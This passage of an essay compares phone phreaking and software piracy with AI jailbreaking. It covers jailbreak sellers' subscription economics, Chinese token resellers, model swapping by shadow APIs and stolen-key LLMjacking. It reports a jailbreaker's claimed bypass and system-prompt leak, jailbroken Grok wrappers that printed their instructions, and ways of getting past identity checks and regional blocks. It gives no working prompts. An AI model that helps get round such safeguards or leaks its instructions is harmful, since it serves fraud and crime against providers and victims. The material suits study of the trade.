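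He has built this reputation on speed, as a release group does. A release group with a good supplier can start before its rivals, but when a provider launches a model, the public can usually start on it at the same moment. Journalists are already following the launch, so jailbreakers get an audience that the provider has paid for. Each new model restarts the competition, so a jailbreaker can't rely for long on having beaten an old one.

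Jailbreakers have no equivalent of the piracy scene's nuke to settle whether a claimed jailbreak is real. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Pliny soon claimed to have bypassed its safeguards by using several AI agents together. He also published what he described as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not confirm that the prompt was genuine and said his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards.

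The two sides may have been using different standards. Most of Pliny's followers see any answer that the model should have refused as a success, while a provider may count only answers that get past the protections it considers most important. In the warez scene, rival groups can run a disputed crack themselves, and their own reputations suffer if they judge it unfairly. Anthropic knows better than anyone what its safeguards are supposed to stop, but its interest in saying that they held is as obvious as Pliny's in saying that they didn't.

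### The conflict between fame and secrecy

Someone who discovers a bypass gains status only if others learn of it, and those others may include the police and the company that can fix it. Keeping the bypass secret avoids this risk, but then hardly anyone knows what its discoverer achieved.

Phreaks dealt with this by using pseudonyms and boasting mostly to one another. The telephone network was slow to change, so arrest was the more immediate danger. But trouble with the authorities could also raise a phreak's standing. Joe Engressia, a blind student who could whistle the control tone, got into trouble at college for whistling free calls for other students. Rosenbaum reports that the newspaper coverage led phreaks around the country to call Engressia, who put them in touch with one another. The Esquire article then brought the phreaks a much wider audience. It made Captain Crunch a celebrity,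 and he was arrested within a year.

The warez scene found a more durable answer by giving the fame to the group and hiding its members. Groups boast by name in their information files, to readers who don't know who belongs to them. Even this fame is supposed to stay inside the scene. Eve calls it "deliberately limited" in the announcement of his book, and in many of its documents the scene condemns people who tell outsiders about it.

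A member can still prove what he has done without saying who he is. A man who claimed to belong to a release group contacted TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, and agreed with its reporters on a string of characters to plant in an upcoming release. The string soon appeared. TorrentFreak could then confirm in *Pirates* (2019) that its source had access to the group's work. The article disclosed little more than that the group had been active since 2018 and had already put out dozens of releases in 2019.

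Earning status under a nickname has drawbacks. A cracker can't put his best work on a résumé, and if he drops the nickname to avoid the police, he loses his reputation unless he tells the right people who he used to be. A nickname also doesn't hide his group's importance. Basamanowicz, in a thesis on release groups, suggests that police target the crackers in prominent ones. Investigators can therefore use the rankings and greetings that honor a group to decide where to start.

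Well-known jailbreakers hide much less. Pliny publishes his jailbreaks, though he keeps his name private and the hosts of a podcast disguised his voice when he appeared in December 2025. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), the description of that episode, presents him as a leader of BT6, a collective of 28 hackers "obsessed with radical transparency", and mentions that he turned down a challenge from Anthropic to test its safeguards.

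The version of *Summon a demon and bind it* published in the journal PLOS One reports that many of the jailbreaks demonstrated to the researchers no longer work on the most popular models, partly because the community is so open. Participants saw methods fail from one week to the next even while the interviews were going on, but this didn't discourage them. One professional could not think of a model that his team had failed to make misbehave.

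Participants who worried about AI's dangers published jailbreaks to get them fixed. A fix also does little harm to someone who mainly wants recognition, because the dated post and screenshots remain after the jailbreak stops working. A fix hurts those who wanted the model's answers. The Discord users who asked one another not to post their prompts in 2023 seem to have been in that position, as would anyone who had built a business on a working jailbreak.

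People can give jailbreaks away without losing much as long as the next one is fairly easy to find. If a good one took months of work, publishing it would use up something its discoverer could not quickly replace, and even people whose status depends on publicity would have a reason to hold back. Pliny, who had become known by publishing jailbreaks, withheld a technique in July 2026.

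## How a hobby becomes a trade

Someone who keeps a bypass secret can also sell it. In all three communities some people did, generally where four conditions held: buyers wanted the result but lacked the skill to get it; the seller could package the bypass for them to use without learning how it worked; the seller had a way to take their money; and the risk of getting caught looked small compared with what the seller could earn.

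Skilled members make poor customers because they can do the job themselves or get a friend to help for free. Most of the money has come from people with no interest in the hobby.

### Blue boxes for bookmakers and students

In 1973 the FBI in Las Vegas found a man who had built a blue box at home from electronic parts. It was about two and a half feet long, and his wife used it to call her mother in Miami once a week. The agent on the case described it to the National Wiretap Commission, and Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints the testimony. Al Gilbertson, the blue box maker in Rosenbaum's Esquire article, had designed one that fit inside a cigarette box. Few people could build a box that small, so those who wanted one had to buy it.

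Gilbertson said he had charged $1,500 for each blue box until the front man for a Las Vegas syndicate ordered a thousand at $300 each. The syndicate wanted to place bets from coast to coast, which meant keeping lines open for hours. At the mid-1950s rate of $5.90 for ten minutes between Miami and Denver, a $300 box would have paid for itself in about eight and a half hours. Rates had fallen by 1971, but a bookmaker would still have recovered the price quickly. Gilbertson said he had lined up a manufacturer in the Philippines. Rosenbaum had only Gilbertson's word for all this, and Gilbertson said the deal was ready to go but did not claim to have delivered the boxes.

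Other evidence supports the link with gambling. *Fun with Dick and Jane* (Gum and Oxford, about 1978), an article in AT&T's own magazine, traced the company's first successful prosecutions to detection equipment it had tried out in the 1960s. Many of the major offenders had ties to organized crime. AT&T had a reason to stress this, because it wanted the public to stop thinking of phone fraud as a prank. But criminals did have a reason besides price to use a blue box, since it left no record of whom they had called.

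In *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, a New York Times report reprinted in 1978, Kleinfield mentions that motive and gives the best figures on who used the boxes. The phone company had questioned 653 users over the previous few years. Nearly half were businessmen, and criminals were the next largest group. The company was probably more likely to catch people who made many calls, so the figures may understate the number of students and hobbyists. Even so, by the late 1970s much of the demand came from people who just wanted cheap or untraceable calls.

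Hobbyists who taught one another had never needed distributors, but some sellers were well organized. AT&T's lawyer told the commission about a ring of manufacturers, nationwide distributors and business customers that 16 telephone companies had helped investigate in 1971 and 1972.

Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak worked on a much smaller scale. Jobs suggested a price of about $170, according to *From “phreaks” to Apple* (2013), Salon's extract from Lapsley's book, and they sold the boxes door to door in the Berkeley dormitories. They would knock and ask for somebody they had made up. When the occupant looked confused, they explained that they meant the guy who made all the free phone calls. An occupant who got excited was a likely buyer and probably wouldn't turn them in.

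Adam Schoolsky, a teenage phreak they had met by chance on a loop-around line, helped build the boxes. They got orders for about ten boxes at a time through an older friend of his who had Hollywood connections.

Bonhams' *Blue Box, 1972* (2020), an auction listing for one of Wozniak's circuit boards, lists parts at $40 a box, a price of $150 and earnings of about $6,000 for Wozniak and Jobs. Wozniak's guesses at how many they sold have ranged from 30 to 50, while Jobs remembered about a hundred. If the $6,000 was revenue, they would have sold 40 boxes at full price and kept $4,400 after paying for parts. If it was profit, they would have sold about 55. A hundred boxes would have brought in $15,000, so Jobs's number is hard to reconcile with the reported earnings unless they sold many at a discount.

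Whatever the total, Wozniak thought it worked out to a "low-paid salary", because each box took so long to build. Sales dwindled after the summer of 1972. He had put a note in every box promising a free repair if the box came back with the note inside. The FBI later seized several boxes from customers and recorded the notes, but never connected them to the two sellers.

In a third kind of business, customers didn't need a blue box. Kleinfield describes three blue box owners in New York who sold individual calls to poor people, claiming to offer discount rates but charging more than the phone company did. More than 300 people paid them before the company detected the calls and billed the customers as well. These customers couldn't make the calls themselves and evidently didn't know what a call should cost.

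### Pirated discs and modified consoles

The warez scene's ban on selling applied only to its members. Once a release had leaked to the lower tiers, anyone could charge for it, even without the skill to crack software.

People who sold pirated software in the 1990s were mostly charging for delivery. A game that filled a CD took more than a day to download over an ordinary modem, if the connection held, so it was much faster to buy the disc from a market stall. In the Netherlands, a series of compilation discs called Twilight collected cracked games and programs by the dozen. Websites then brought in customers who would never have visited a stall. BuysUSA.com, which sold copied business software by mail, took in millions of dollars between 2002 and 2005.

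Other sites charged for the download itself. Companies that hosted files for the public sold subscriptions for faster downloads, and some paid users whose uploads were popular. Some topsites even charged for accounts, a practice the scene calls pay-to-leech and forbids. Disc sellers lost much of their advantage as home connections got faster, because customers could get the same files free without knowing much about computers.

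Console modification chips were suited to sale from the start. When Sony launched the PlayStation in the mid-1990s, its official discs carried a code that home CD burners couldn't reproduce, and the console rejected discs without it. A small chip added to the console supplied the missing code, so the owner could play copied discs as well as genuine games released only in other countries.

A software cracker could give his work to a million people at no extra cost, but a modchip maker had to buy a part for each customer. Most console owners couldn't solder, so someone also had to install the chip for them. Charging for parts and labor seemed normal even to people who would never have charged for a file. Phone phreaks also shared the tones for free, but a blue box cost $40 in parts and took a good deal of time to build.

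Even when hardware is involved, free tools can exist alongside paid ones. Owners of early Nintendo Switch consoles could buy SX OS, Team Xecuter's software for running copied games, or download Atmosphère, which volunteers wrote and gave away. Both bypassed the console's protections, but SX OS was easier to set up and supported piracy, which Atmosphère's developers hadn't designed their software to do.

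### Jailbreaks by subscription

Sellers moved into AI within months of ChatGPT's release. WormGPT, which appeared on a hacking forum in June 2023, cost between €60 a month and €5,000 for a private installation, Enterprise Security Tech reports. It closed that August, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its developer. WormGPT ran on an open model, so it didn't depend on a jailbreak. By February 2025, someone on the crime forum BreachForums was advertising a wrapper around xAI's model Grok that did depend on one, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

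Kriminal.ai, one of the best-documented services of 2026, resells Grok in much the same way. It operates on the open web, where Google indexes it, and takes payment in cryptocurrency. The security company behind ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found five price tiers:

| Tier | Price per month | Messages per month |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited |
| Agent | $12.99 | about 200 |
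| Operative | $34.99 | about 600 |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | about 1,200 |
| Ghost | $99 | about 1,800 |

Customers can also pay ten cents a message, or between 55 and 90 cents for a file of publicly available information about a person. The sellers denied on a crime forum that their product was a jailbreak on top of another company's model. But the site's code listed Grok as the main model, and when ThreatDown's researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it answered Grok 4. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but Todd points out in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the evidence for Claude is weaker, because the chatbot's answers didn't confirm it and the code didn't show how the sellers got access.

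Kriminal.ai advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody outside the company has verified either figure. If both were right, users had sent an average of about eight messages each, so many people probably tried the site and few used it heavily. At ten cents a message, the site would have earned $1,840, though subscriptions could have brought in more.

Luciferus, an uncensored AI service, competes with jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos spotted it on August 24 on Exploit, another criminal forum. The advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website charged $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos couldn't explain the difference. The seller claimed the model was his own, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was a version of Qwen, an open model from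 the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest tier for malware, it produced code, but they didn't test whether the code worked.

On March 13, 2026, a seller who calls himself Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language crime forum, explaining that he was new and wanted to earn trust. One hundred days later he returned with an automated service, built around a jailbroken Claude model, that looks for weaknesses in websites. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners to help him make money from it. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) gives no price for the service and no evidence that anyone has paid. Still, Trim gave away a method to earn respect, as hobbyists do, and then tried to turn that respect into customers.

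Prices elsewhere vary widely. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes what the security company Trellix found in the first half of 2026. MessiahGPT, advertised on BreachForums, gave new users 50 free queries and then cost from $8 a month. One version of APEX AI, a tool for planning attacks, cost $100 a month. DarkGPT was advertised through Russian-language Telegram channels. Xanthorox, examined in Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency.

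Many customers can't tell what they are buying, so a higher price doesn't always mean a better service. Cisco Talos researchers posed as customers for *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* and found that the man selling FraudGPT had no working product and had already cheated several buyers. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, a December 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, describes darknet sellers who pass off ordinary models as special hacking AI and overcharge for them.

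The cheapest end of the market has the same problem. A Chinese radio reporter paid 1.2 yuan, about 18 US cents, on a second-hand trading site for a tutorial that promised endless free premium membership of the chatbot Doubao. When it didn't work, the seller suggested trying another device (李, 2026, *几块钱就能享受高阶会员 二手平台“破解版AI”靠谱吗*).

A lack of skill turns people into customers but also makes them easy to cheat. Sellers can ease buyers' suspicion with free samples, which is probably why Kriminal.ai has a free tier, MessiahGPT gave away 50 queries and Trim looked for testers.

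### Why fast patching favors subscriptions and larger sellers

All of these services charged by the month except Trim's, which had no published price. Blue boxes and modification chips sold for a single payment. The main reason for the difference is probably that the older products could be expected to work for longer. A blue box worked for years because AT&T couldn't change its signaling without replacing equipment across the country, and Sony couldn't alter a PlayStation it had already sold. An AI provider, by contrast, can fix a weakness in a closed model for every user at once.

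A simple model shows what this does to a seller. Suppose a jailbreak costs D dollars to find and lasts L days, and each subscriber pays p dollars a month. Over the life of the jailbreak, one subscriber pays pL/30. The number of subscribers needed to cover the cost of finding it is therefore:

n = 30D / (pL)

The following figures are illustrative, with D at $1,500 and p at $60. Whenever a jailbreak stops working, the seller must find another at the same cost.

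| Each jailbreak lasts | Monthly cost of jailbreaks | Subscribers to break even | Monthly result with 50 subscribers | Monthly result with 200 subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1,500 | 25 | $1,500 profit | $10,500 profit |
| 5 days | $9,000 | 150 | $6,000 loss | $3,000 profit |

When the provider cuts a jailbreak's lifespan from 30 days to five, the small seller goes out of business, while the large one survives with a smaller profit. Finding a jailbreak costs the same however many people use it, so a seller with more subscribers pays less per subscriber. The large seller may also gain the customers the small one lost.

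Fast patching also changes what customers will pay for. Hardly anyone would spend much on a jailbreak prompt that might fail tomorrow, but with a subscription the seller has to replace it. Wozniak's repair guarantee gave his buyers similar reassurance, though he could expect few repairs. Sellers of access to AI accounts now promise a free replacement if the provider bans an account, according to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026).

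A subscription also helps the seller keep his prompt secret. If he sold the text, his first customer could post it on Reddit. A service like Kriminal.ai instead adds its jailbreak to each request without showing it to the customer. But the protection isn't very good. When ThreatDown's researchers asked the chatbot for its instructions, it printed them in full.

The model leaves out some costs. Kriminal.ai has to pay for the Grok answers it resells, which probably explains its limits on messages. If serving each subscriber cost $20 a month, only $40 of the $60 would be left for finding jailbreaks. The break-even points would rise to 38 subscribers at 30 days and 225 at five days.

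Finding a jailbreak may also cost far less than $1,500. Earlier Sophos research, summarized by Cyber Security News, found that most jailbreaks on crime forums were already public elsewhere, with little sign of original work. A seller who spends $50 worth of time adapting a free prompt needs only five subscribers to cover that cost, even if the jailbreak lasts just five days. Fast patching therefore hurts small sellers only when the next jailbreak is hard to find. Hobbyists who publish their jailbreaks may be unintentionally keeping some of these sellers in business.

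Size also has a drawback. A service has to advertise to attract 150 subscribers, and the provider's staff can read the advertisements and sign up. A popular service may therefore lose its jailbreaks sooner than an obscure one, which would offset some of the advantage of being larger.

Sellers can avoid patches altogether by switching to an open model, because no provider can patch a copy that runs on the seller's own computers. Markovic notes that services like Luciferus last longer than jailbreaks for this reason. However, the seller has to pay for computing power, and the model may be less capable than the best closed ones. If providers fix jailbreaks faster, some of the trade will probably move to open models, which would not make the people its customers target any safer.

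### The communities that stayed mostly unpaid

A hobby of this kind does not necessarily turn into a business. Somebody has sold bypasses in every case described here, but the people who found them often went on sharing them for free while others made money.

Gilbertson told Rosenbaum that phreaks shared the full list of organ notes for the control tones and would mail a cassette of the tones to anyone without an organ. The Village Voice's *Hackers Before There Were ‘Hackers’* reports that an early convention included a workshop on blue boxes, open enough that a barely disguised agent taped it. In the late 1970s, a well-known phreak told AT&T's magazine that he would teach anyone who wanted to learn, including the phone company. He had been to prison and said he hoped to improve his image, so he had reason to play down any interest in money, but he was offering free lessons when a working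 box cost about $300.

The warez scene is a stronger counterexample, because it lasted for decades without becoming a trade, even though its releases were plainly worth money. Its rules against selling can't fully explain this, since people break rules when it pays. A member who sold releases also risked losing his access to everyone else's and the reputation he had spent years building. Payments would have left evidence for the police, and once a release had leaked, he would have been competing with free copies of it.

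The free supply in AI is very large. ThreatDown (2026) counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that their publishers had labeled "uncensored" or something similar. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The count relies on the publishers' own labels, one person can download a model repeatedly, and many users have no criminal purpose. But even a small fraction of 22 million would far exceed the 2,300 users that Kriminal.ai claimed.

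The criminal forums don't show a simple move toward paid chatbots either. ReliaQuest, another security company, found that criminals now discuss models built for crime less often than mainstream or uncensored open ones, and that most find it more realistic to misuse an existing model than to build one. Some may be paying for that misuse, so the finding is evidence against the market for models built for crime more than against the whole trade. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes a market of growing "commercial maturity". But security companies find these services by searching for advertisements, and they sell protection against the threats they find. An advertisement shows only that someone hopes to make money, and Kriminal.ai's own figures suggest that few people may be paying.

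Buyers pay mainly for convenience and for access to better models than they can run at home. If free jailbreaks for the best models became scarce, more people would have a reason to pay, and anyone who could still find one would have more reason to sell it.

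## The market for access to models

Many people who buy AI access outside a provider's authorized channels want the ordinary model for less money, or in a country where the provider doesn't sell it, rather than anything the provider forbids. "Call-sell" operators ran a similar trade on the telephone network in the 1980s and 1990s, letting people phone abroad for a few dollars and leaving somebody else with the bill.

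### Cheap calls on stolen codes

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that phone fraud had changed since the days of the blue box. There were more long-distance companies, and customers had more calling cards and authorization codes for thieves to steal.

Some sellers stole codes by watching or listening to callers at pay phones, and others bought them from middlemen who dealt with hackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Card Fraud Flourishes Among Recent Immigrants* (1993) describes a crowd in a parking lot pushing scraps of paper with phone numbers into a white sedan, then driving off after it. One customer, a 23-year-old father, said that calling El Salvador from home cost $1.50 a minute, while a seller charged him $15 for an hour or two, a saving of 83 to 92 percent. He knew the codes were stolen and thought it was wrong, but he couldn't afford the normal rate, and his son had no other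 way to talk to his grandparents.

New York's main market for fraudulent calls was the Port Authority Bus Terminal in Manhattan. Bichler and Clarke's *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal* describes hustlers who reportedly reserved one group of phones for calls to China and another for India. In April 1990 the terminal's 347 pay phones took in $210,954, more than twice as much as the pay phones at LaGuardia and JFK airports combined. *Time* cites a newspaper estimate that $11 million in fraudulent calls came from the terminal's phones that year.

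The Los Angeles Times (1987) describes other sellers who posed as a long-distance company and offered unlimited calls for $150 a month. They sold the same few codes repeatedly, sometimes paid the first month's bill, and then disappeared, so their customers lost money too.

Estimates of the total losses vary widely. AT&T lost $70 million to false billings in 1982, according to Time's *Fraud on the phone*, or about 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. *Telecom Fraud* (1994), a proposal for new rules by the federal telephone regulator, the FCC, gives industry and Secret Service estimates from the early 1990s for all toll fraud. They range from $1 billion to $5 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 to 2.9 percent of the industry's billings. Time's *Reach Out and Rob Someone* estimated that street call-selling cost only $6.5 million to $11 million a year nationwide, no more than the later estimate for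 one bus terminal.

The estimates cover different years and kinds of fraud. They may also overstate what phone companies lost, because many of these customers would not have made an hour-long call at the full price.

Phone companies at first absorbed much of the cost of fraudulent calls. Then hackers began to target office switchboards, which let traveling employees dial in and make calls at their employer's expense, and the phone companies billed the employers for the fraud. Chartways complained to the FCC after AT&T charged it for a flood of calls to Pakistan. The FCC decided that Chartways had to pay because it controlled its switchboard and had done nothing to prevent the fraud. A securities industry group told the FCC that hackers had moved to switchboards because phone companies had cracked down hard on stolen cards, and that the companies had no incentive to stop switchboard fraud.

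### Four layers of sellers and buyers

The trade in AI access has a similar structure but is much easier to run remotely. The best account is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May.

| Layer | Stolen phone calls | AI access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Hackers and people who spied on callers | Merchants with accounts in bulk, and key thieves |
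| Wholesalers | Middlemen who sold codes | Access resellers |
| Retailers | Hustlers who placed the calls | Sellers on shopping sites |
| Customers | Mostly people phoning home | Developers, students, researchers and companies |

An access reseller, which Chinese customers call a transfer station, runs a server outside China. The server forwards each customer's request to the provider as if it came from a legitimate account, then returns the answer. Customers pay in yuan through ordinary payment apps. Some are retailers who repackage the access and sell it on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. The reseller's main job is to keep finding new accounts as the provider closes old ones.

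Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one reseller, the reseller's suppliers and customers are still there, and Qian expects a replacement to appear quickly. Setting one up takes little programming because free software handles the accounts, billing and routing.

Some resellers operate openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude, according to another occupant. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, reports that resellers also advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. The size of the whole market is much less certain. Markovic (2026) gives one figure in the title, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, and another of more than 10,800 servers, so the two presumably count different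 things.

### How resellers can charge so little

According to Qian, resellers usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1. At 6.5 to 7.3 yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 85 percent, which is within the 70 to 90 percent she gives.

Some sellers charge even less. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) ranks resellers by their median discount. The cheapest charged 97.8 percent below the official price, and the tenth cheapest 94.1 percent below. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan, or about 2 cents, per dollar of usage, though Lenhard mistakenly describes it as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent.

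Qian describes three sources of profit, which Chinese developers call "one fish, three meals". The first is a markup on access that the reseller obtained cheaply. Resellers collect free trial credit through many accounts, buy other people's unused allowances, and exploit discounts meant for companies and schools. They also split one flat-rate subscription among many customers. Some accounts cost them nothing because someone opened them with a stolen credit card, but Qian could not establish how common this is.

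Dividing a subscription works because heavy use costs much less under a flat rate than when the provider charges by the token. If a reseller buys Anthropic's $200 monthly plan, the discount he offers determines how much usage he must sell to get his money back:

| Discount | Price for $1 of official usage | Usage needed to recover $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 cents | $667 |
| 85% | 15 cents | $1,333 |
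| 90% | 10 cents | $2,000 |
| 97.8% | 2.2 cents | about $9,100 |

A seller who shares a subscription at 85 percent off might cover its cost, depending on the plan's limits. At 97.8 percent off, he would have to sell usage with a list value of more than 45 times the subscription's price. The lowest prices therefore suggest that the seller gets accounts for almost nothing or makes money in some other way.

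Resellers can send a request to a cheaper model and put the expensive model's name on the answer. Customers may also use more tokens than they would with the provider. When a reseller keeps switching accounts, the customer loses the lower rate that providers charge for text they have recently processed. Qian suspects that some resellers also inflate usage on purpose. If a customer ends up paying for twice as many tokens, an advertised discount of 85 percent is really 70 percent.

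A third possible source of income for resellers is the sale of logs, the records of what customers asked and what the model answered. Other developers could use them to train their own models, especially logs of long programming sessions. Several Chinese developers say that resellers make their real profit from logs and offer cheap access only to attract customers, but this is unverified. Collections of Claude's outputs circulate online without a clear source, but Qian found no proof that resellers systematically sell their logs.

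If they do, a reseller could lose money on every token and still make a profit overall, and raising the cost of accounts would do less to drive him out of business.

A seller who charged 97 percent below the official price could afford to honor a replacement guarantee only if new accounts cost him very little. He could also disappear, so his guarantee would be worth less than a shop's.

### Testing what resellers deliver

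The best test of these services is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from CISPA, a German research center for information security. The researchers call the services shadow APIs. They began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used commercial models through an API, 21 of them through a reseller. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the resellers' addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services.

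The researchers identified 17 services that had been used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and only one had a valid corporate registration in China. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the results.

These background findings cover all 17 services, but the findings about what customers receive cover only three, which the researchers chose for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models from each service, or 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025.

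The researchers checked whether each endpoint served the model it advertised by sending it a set of questions and comparing the style of its answers with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini, but its answers looked like those of a small version of Alibaba's Qwen.

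The test makes too few errors to explain these results. When the researchers ran it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest ones. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail. But a failure doesn't always mean the customer got a worse model. Four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, possibly because a reseller sold whatever access it had under several names.

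The largest drop in quality came on a set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API, but only about 37 percent through each of the three services. All three endpoints had passed the identity check for that model, though Qian cites the result as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the resellers served the real model with its step-by-step reasoning reduced or turned off to save money. The other models they tested on medical questions showed no comparable drop.

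On mathematics and science questions, one of the three services scored less than three percentage points below the official models on average, while another scored almost ten points below. One service charged the official price for its doubtful GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for an older Gemini model. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict the loss of accuracy, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

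Buyers are thus in a weaker position than the people who bought stolen phone calls. A caller knew at once whether the call had reached the right person, but someone who buys access to a model may notice a poor answer only on a difficult task, and even then can't be sure whether the reseller or the model is to blame. Some websites now test resellers, and some sellers use badges to claim that they have passed. A dishonest seller could still send the test questions to the genuine model and customers' questions to a cheap one.

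### Stolen keys and million-dollar bills

In stolen-key resale, or LLMjacking, sellers offer access to AI models through a company's hijacked account. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2, 2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In one case, Antipov reports, criminals sold unlimited AI access for $60. Half a million requests were made through the stolen access in eight hours, and the victim was billed nearly $1 million.

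That is about 17 requests a second, at almost $2 each. The sellers would have needed more than 16,000 customers at $60 to take in $1 million, so they probably earned far less than the victim lost. Stolen phone calls also sold for much less than the victim was charged. A seller who collected $15 for two hours of calling to El Salvador could leave the card's owner with a charge of $180.

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant saw several victims incur charges above $100,000 in a single day. Mandiant also found that some criminals break into accounts, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which combine stolen access from several places and resell it.

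Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case in which thieves connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Small firms are vulnerable too. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a Mexican team that normally spent $180 a month. The thief ran up the $82,000 bill in two days.

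These are probably some of the worst cases, since a company with a small unexplained charge has little reason to hire Mandiant. Google and Palo Alto Networks also sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat, though a million-dollar bill is alarming without exaggeration.

It is harder to tell how much of the cheap access comes from theft. Unit 42 argues that many resellers turn to stolen credentials because they would lose money buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount. Qian's account shows that they have other options, such as free credit and shared subscriptions. Unit 42 responds to thefts, so it would see little of the trade that doesn't involve theft.

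Theft also changes who has a reason to stop the abuse. A provider bears the cost when people collect free credit or overuse a flat-rate plan, so it has a direct interest in stopping them. But when someone steals a key, the provider can bill the key's owner, much as AT&T billed Chartways. Unit 42 finds that victims have very little chance of getting the money back. One of the Mexican developers argued that the provider should have stopped the abnormal jump in charges or asked for confirmation.

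The FCC faced the same question with pay phones. It decided that United Artists, which owned some, did not have to pay AT&T for fraudulent calls, partly because United Artists had tried to prevent them and had repeatedly reported suspicious ones. A similar rule for AI would protect customers who set spending limits and guard their keys. It would also give providers a financial reason to watch for spikes in usage.

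### What identity checks and regional blocks changed

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Qian considers its blocks the most rigorous in the industry. Customers need a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address to register. In September 2025 the company also excluded businesses more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, regardless of where the businesses themselves operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie.

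These measures made it harder for individuals in China to open accounts, which created customers for resellers, who can spread the cost of getting past a check over everyone who uses the account. Each new check has also given suppliers something else to sell. Some provide foreign phone numbers, and others recruit people in poorer countries to complete the identity check in person. Qian points to an earlier black market in iris scans, collected in Cambodia and Kenya and sold for under $30 each. People who sell their faces risk having them used for fraudulent loans.

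Lenhard was still finding discounts above 90 percent in late June, although resellers should have had to raise their prices if the April checks had made accounts scarce. This is only weak evidence that the checks failed, because it doesn't include comparable prices from before April. Anthropic also checks only selected users, and a reseller might cover higher costs by swapping models more often instead of raising prices.

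Checks may also push resellers toward theft. A hijacked business account already has a real owner, a payment method and a history of ordinary use, so its new user doesn't have to invent an identity. The available figures don't show whether stolen keys have replaced accounts opened under false names. But the securities group described a similar shift in phone fraud, from stolen cards to office switchboards, and witnesses told the FCC that people committing toll fraud switched methods whenever one became harder.

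The Port Authority's first block on international calls failed, but its second worked. In December 1990 the terminal's managers blocked direct international dialing from its pay phones. The hustlers left but soon came back, because they found they could still call abroad using the long-distance companies' access codes. For a time the managers had to gate off 110 phones outside rush hour. In 1992 a consultant reprogrammed the phones to block international calls by every route and to stop callers from dialing onward through office switchboards. The hustlers disappeared, and Bichler and Clarke found no sign that they had moved to the Port Authority's other buildings.

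The complete block hardly inconvenienced honest users, because commuters mostly called home to say that their bus was late. It would not have worked at the airports, where travelers needed to call abroad. AI providers have the same problem as the airports, since a reseller's customer and an honest one may both spend the day asking a model to fix code, and providers have no feature to turn off that honest customers don't need.

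Even a large operation can look ordinary when each account is viewed separately. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators connected to Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. The alleged purpose was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. If every account stayed open for the whole period, each averaged only 26 exchanges a day, fewer than many programmers would make.

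Uren expects any restriction short of an outright ban to have limited effect, because the market is profitable enough to adapt. Feldman is more hopeful and argues that the US government has the tools to act against resellers. Both could be right about different parts of the market. The authorities may be able to close a large reseller with known owners, but developers who can't buy Claude legally will still look for another.

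### Why ordinary buyers matter for safety

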